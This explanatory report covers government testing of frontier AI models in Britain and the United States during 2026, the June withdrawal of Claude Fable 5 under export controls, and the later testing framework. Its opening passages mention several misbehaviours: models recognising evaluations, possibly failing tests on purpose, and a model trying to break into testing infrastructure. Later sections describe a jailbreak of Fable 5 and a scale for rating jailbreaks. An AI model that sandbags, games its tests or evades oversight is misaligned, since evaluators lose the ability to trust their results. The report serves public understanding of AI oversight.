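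Models may also recognise tests. In one experiment, outside evaluators asked Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from imitations produced with testing software, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. The same evaluators had found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research in tests where nothing prompted the model to try, but they advised caution because the model may have recognised those tests. A dangerous model might also fail a hacking test on purpose and so look safe, but a model without the skill to break into a network could not fake success.

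A model might cheat, so testers have to check successes too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a model that tried to get into the testing infrastructure after a set-up mistake made a cyber test impossible. Reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check on what it is doing, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Realistic tests carry risks. In the evaluation where agents acted against real people, AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after reporting the incident in August. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests. Developers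 kept building models in the meantime. A law that made release depend on a government test would have to specify what happens when the government cannot run the test.

### How officials and security experts used the findings

Governments wanted information about the model from a source other than Anthropic. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, argues that AISI was well placed to provide it because it had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors. A developer can also compare its own models over time, but AISI had tested models from competing companies on the same cyber range.

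In Britain, the findings led to security advice for businesses. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, which advises organisations on how to protect themselves. AISI's report on Mythos Preview, the most capable hacking model yet tested, recommended regular security updates, strict control over who can access which systems, and thorough logging. It also referred readers to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protection against common online threats. This advice follows from the test results. According to Anthropic's summary, the ranges in the outside tests contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused login details, all of which a company can fix without AI. By May, the NCSC had also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

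The AI Security Institute later wrote that the jumps in capability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April had prompted international warnings to act. It also compared the leading closed models with models whose weights anyone can download, which matters because defenders have an advantage only until attackers can get similar tools without safeguards. The best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well on single cyber challenges as Opus 4.6 had in February. A lag of about four months on those tasks gives Anthropic's partners only a little time to repair their software.

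Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June just after Anthropic released the successor model Mythos 5, recounts sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support this. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, so Mythos Preview did not go unmatched for long. But the match is poor evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because both models were well ahead of the trend AISI had estimated in February. Whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model also depends on how quickly defenders could use the extra time and how soon a rival would sell something similar.

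RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* cited AISI's findings to argue that tests should include active defenders, because models may soon master ranges without them. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Irregular and others were developing new tests of offensive skills.

AISI had reached the same view of its own tests. Its set of single challenges contained only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences so it can still tell the strongest models apart.

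## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its five agreements

Most frontier developers are American, but the American government spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the Department of Commerce. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* mentions an order from President Donald Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, and the last name change followed that order.

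### A reporting duty and two agreements

The Biden administration used both a legal reporting duty and voluntary access. The duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The duty applied to any company developing a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, which was more than any model known at the time had needed. The company had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and the results of its red-teaming.

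Under the order, officials would learn only what a developer had found when it tested its own model. The order did not entitle them to examine the model themselves or to delay its release.

In August 2024 the institute signed separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would have access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, explained that they were not legally binding.

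The first model that the US institute tested jointly with its British counterpart was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their results four weeks later, on 19 November. Although the work was called joint, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel and then shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) named the model and described the methods in detail, including the prompt for the automated grader in the American safeguard tests.

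### How voluntary testing outlived the duty

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. For a few weeks the institute looked likely to close too. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had reached the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left in early February. Later that month Fortune (2025) warned that planned dismissals of federal workers on probation might put an end to the institute, because most of its staff were recent hires.

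The dismissals did not extend to the institute. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. Elon Musk was leading the cuts, and his company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025 and complained about regulation in the guise of national security. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to impose standards, so the change removed few limits on innovators. Its job did change, as CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess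 foreign AI systems as well as American ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The end of the 2023 reporting duty is weak evidence that voluntary arrangements last longer than legal ones. Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report; a president had applied an old law to them by executive order, which the next president could undo with a signature. Repealing a statute written for the purpose would have required another act of Congress. The industry's support for the institute is better evidence for voluntary testing, since companies that merely tolerated the tests could have kept quiet and let the institute close.

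### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the three agreements as new, though xAI had evidently signed something a year earlier. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic now had updated memorandums.

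The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, and also cover research and information sharing. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI did for AISI. The word "frequently" describes common practice, and developers may not be obliged to do this.

Testing can happen in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may join. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies to examine the national security risks of AI. The testing is meant to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer with a bad result decides for itself what to fix.

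CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements therefore produced real work, but it is hard to say how much. NIST did not list the models or their developers, separate tests done before release from those done after, or explain whether three rounds on one model count as one evaluation or three. AISI's December 2025 figure of more than 30 counts systems rather than evaluations, so the two totals can't be used to tell which body had done more. NIST also did not report how often a test led a developer to change a model or postpone its release.

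The texts of the agreements are not public either, so outsiders cannot check how early a developer must provide a model, whether the developer can refuse a particular test, or who decides what CAISI may publish. They also cannot compare the 2024 memorandums with the renegotiated versions to see what the new administration wanted changed.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and it later redirected to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department offered no explanation. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reports that Commerce officials and national security aides were then fighting over who should evaluate AI models, in what one person called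 a "knife fight". It is unknown whether the deletion was related to that dispute. The testing was still going on in the summer, according to two people familiar with CAISI's work cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The removal of Collin Burns

About two weeks before those agreements, CAISI had seemed about to get a director who had worked for AI developers. Collin Burns had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, but he lasted only four days.

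A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell, who covers the White House for the Daily Signal, that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Mitchell, Burns was still going through the hiring process when Commerce chose Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

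The Washington Post gave another reason, according to a summary by the trade publication MeriTalk. The Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

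The Post's explanation fits the known facts better than a general rule about conflicts of interest. One can argue that someone who just left a developer should not oversee tests of its models, and AISI faces the same worry about its own recruits. But Commerce did not make that argument in public, and it kept Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. If the Post is right, a company's quarrel with the Pentagon determined who would run the body that tests all five companies' models.

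Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks but had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press.

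### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies but would not publish its findings while the government implemented a new executive order. The order gave security agencies the lead in testing models' cyber capabilities.

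The Journal relied on unnamed sources for its report of the instruction. The effect is better established, because the Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

The reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could use advanced models such as Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the pause directly and told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

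Security is a reasonable reason to keep some findings secret, but a weaker one for stopping assessments altogether, since a tester can publish scores without the methods. AISI had done that with Mythos Preview two months earlier, and British officials used the results to tell businesses how to protect themselves.

Senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure and wanted the National Security Agency involved. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had earned the trust of leading developers. He also valued its public warnings about Chinese models, citing its evaluations of DeepSeek, which had found serious security weaknesses. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent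 possible".

Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, raised a narrower complaint in August. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. He asked Lutnick to respond by 1 September and justify the reported omission, the blocked reports, the deleted web page and the loss of two directors.

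The halt was never complete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the reported instruction. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI has also continued to publish advice on methods. It is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task.

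Both of those assessments concern Chinese models. This may only be because CAISI needs no agreement to test an open model such as GLM-5.2 and has no partner's commercial secrets to protect. But CAISI's mandate also includes promoting American dominance of international standards, and a government that publishes the faults of foreign products but not those of its own country's products will find it hard to persuade other countries that its tests are impartial. The halt also leaves Americans worse informed than in November 2024, when they could at least read a technical report on a leading American model four weeks after its release.

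A private partner can still publish some of the results of its work with CAISI. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale developed it under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and that the government chose chemistry. Scale keeps the questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

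The company ran about 30 frontier models on the test. The typical model got about half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this. The results are useful public information about safeguards, though they were published by a company rather than the government.

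### Money, staff and influence

The Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

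CAISI's team is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as among the best in Washington. Its influence is harder to see. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings in confidence. The lack of credit does not mean that CAISI did no work. In 2025 both companies publicly credited CAISI as well as AISI with improving their safeguards, and CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 only days before the government forced the model offline.

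AISI has closer ties to the rest of its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cyber-defence agency. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems the government may buy. But CAISI had only a peripheral part in the most important decisions about models in 2026, according to Transformer.

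Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of this arrangement, including some of the centre's supporters, fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. If the centre had the president's attention, it would more easily get its warnings acted on but would find it harder to publish any that embarrassed him.

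On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million in funding and require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the centre could then do much the same work as now, "but maybe a little bit better". The law would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish. Developers could still refuse to give CAISI their models unless Congress also passed one of the separate proposals to make testing mandatory.

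## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 by government order in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market for nearly three weeks, although Congress has never given a public body the job of approving or recalling AI models. American and British government testers had examined one of the two, Claude Fable 5, in the weeks before its release.

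Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

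It is unclear what the government told Anthropic after these tests. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected. The difference mattered little in practice, because the government acted against the model three days later.

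### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

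On Friday, officials tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only as a "last resort", after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

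In both accounts, the government wanted the model offline before it turned to export controls, and Anthropic did not comply. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An Anthropic source told Axios that the demand came at 1 p.m. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., which would have given the company a little over four hours to assess the concern and persuade officials they were wrong. An official said the conversations had started earlier in the day.

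By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Axios later reported that some developers' automated work had stopped mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including Chinese ones.

### How the export control letter worked

American export law restricts what companies may send abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets these restrictions through published rules. But it can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

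In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The instruction, quoted in a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted, applied "until further notice". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The instruction applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. On the department's reading, letting a Canadian visitor use Fable 5 in Chicago would have counted as an export to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but many of Anthropic's employees were not.

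Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. This seems to have been what the government wanted. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalled that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

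The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It did not explain how they would do so. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the company had to infer from conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted it.

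### Whether the law allowed it

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter, however, covered foreigners from every country, including allies, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

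The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

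The government has two possible replies. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation, so giving access amounts to giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

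Before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who discussed the letter with Herrera and Nolan, said it was on "very shaky legal ground". The department's own earlier opinions make Bullock's view more convincing than Rozenshtein's. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

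Members of Congress wanted to know the legal basis too. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to identify every legal authority he was relying on and to say whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also requested the technical evidence and asked whether anyone had sought a voluntary pause from Anthropic before the order. They wanted answers by 26 June.

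In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He attributed the order to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. His answer leaves open what CAISI found, and whether it did so before the launch or after Amazon's warning. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention.

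### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic and the administration agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard but disagreed about how much this mattered. Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested less capable models on the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

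Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the researchers' findings. In her view, the model had helped defenders as it was supposed to. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

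Officials described the jailbreak as much more dangerous. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's AI adviser, as writing that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), and that officials felt they had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports officials' claim that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

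If that last claim is right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is irrelevant. Amazon's examples could have been easy flaws that a weak model can find, while the same technique also worked on harder ones that only a strong model can find and exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's reading of the report supports this. The officials published no evidence for their stronger claim, though they could have described a harder test that the model passed and still kept the method secret. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular bypass.

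The administration had a better point about how Anthropic responded. The company had said publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and officials had heard Amodei compare the danger to that of a nuclear bomb. According to Politico, they were baffled when he would not take Fable 5 down to fix a known weakness. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the main problem was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic publicly objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because no developer could release a new model under that standard.

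The government may have had reasons for the order besides the bypass. Anthropic had recently given access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that officials considered export controls then but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how.

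Worries about China fit the letter's language about military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. They would also explain why a good result in pre-release testing did not reassure the government, since red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards could not show whether Anthropic was choosing its Mythos partners carefully enough.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the motives for the order harder to judge. Sacks said the two were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

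### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to a US official cited by Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already resolved everything, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, which led to further fixes.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an approved list, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could control exactly who used it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Also on 26 June, OpenAI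 limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also increases refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

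When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the fix made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without hindering attackers much. The fix would hinder attackers more if officials were right that the bypass could reach abilities Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI was reportedly dissatisfied with the first fixes, but both reports could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports around the time Fable 5 came out, so the testers who could have given an independent account of the dispute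 published nothing about it.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

In June the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, which contributed to the trouble. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a common scale that would score each jailbreak on four criteria, and said it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, including weaker models. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks the jailbreak works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, so a technique that works on the first try scores high. Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique, and methods already circulating online score highest.

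By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain and breadth. But the company also told officials that the technique was relatively simple, which might raise its scores on the other two criteria. The overall rating would then depend on how much each criterion counts, which the June proposal did not settle. It would make sense to give capability gain the most weight, because a technique that yields only useless information does no harm, even if it is easy to use.

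Even with agreed weights, somebody would have to measure the capability gain. If the developer chose the test problems, officials might suspect it of choosing easy ones, and the two sides would have the same argument again. A government tester could choose them instead, but would need access to the model and its safeguards. Under the proposal, Anthropic would respond to the most severe jailbreaks by immediately starting to deploy preliminary mitigations. The proposal did not commit it to taking a model offline, which the administration had asked for.

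### What Anthropic promised and what it wanted

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with its own technical staff on hand to help.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them.
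- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment goes beyond a general promise to cooperate because it covers the safeguards as well as the model. But it does not specify how many days testers will have, who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify, or whether the government may publish its findings.

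The commitments are also less voluntary than they look. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his final letter that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic may still be legally free to withhold its next model from testers, but it now has good reason to fear new controls if it does.

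Kessler extended the warning to other developers. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the United States was by then running a licensing regime while officially denying it, and that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along. Lutnick came close to admitting that such a regime existed when he posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*).

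In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had already called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that such tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, but he also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Sacks had earlier dismissed the company's support for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

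A statute could have required the Commerce Department to show Anthropic its evidence, set a standard for how dangerous a bypass must be before the government can recall a model, and given the company a way to appeal. Voluntary testing gave Anthropic none of these protections, even though the company had cooperated for weeks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned in Fortune (2026) that the order could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government. Even under a statute, Fable 5 might still have been withdrawn. Testers miss things, and a government that learns of a serious danger after a release should be able to act on it, just as drug regulators withdraw medicines they once approved.

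Relations between Anthropic and the administration later recovered. In September, Lutnick introduced Tom Brown, the co-founder who had handled much of the negotiation, to a meeting of G20 ministers. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he said of the company, "They've done what we asked," and added that the administration now trusted it.

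## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before any outside customer gets them, but disclaims any power to require this. Officials finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, at the start of August. They described the rules to a small group of companies and have refused to publish them.

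### Section 3, step by step

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with protecting computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a cyber-defence agency separate from CAISI) 60 days to set up a new process. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

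The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may still not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not make entirely clear what the NSA director determines. The word follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director might do only that. Most commentators assume the director also decides which models have crossed the threshold.

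A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often misdescribe this as 30 days before public release. If the trusted partners have the model for a month before the public does, the government will have first seen it about 60 days before public release. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets but leaves the details to the framework.

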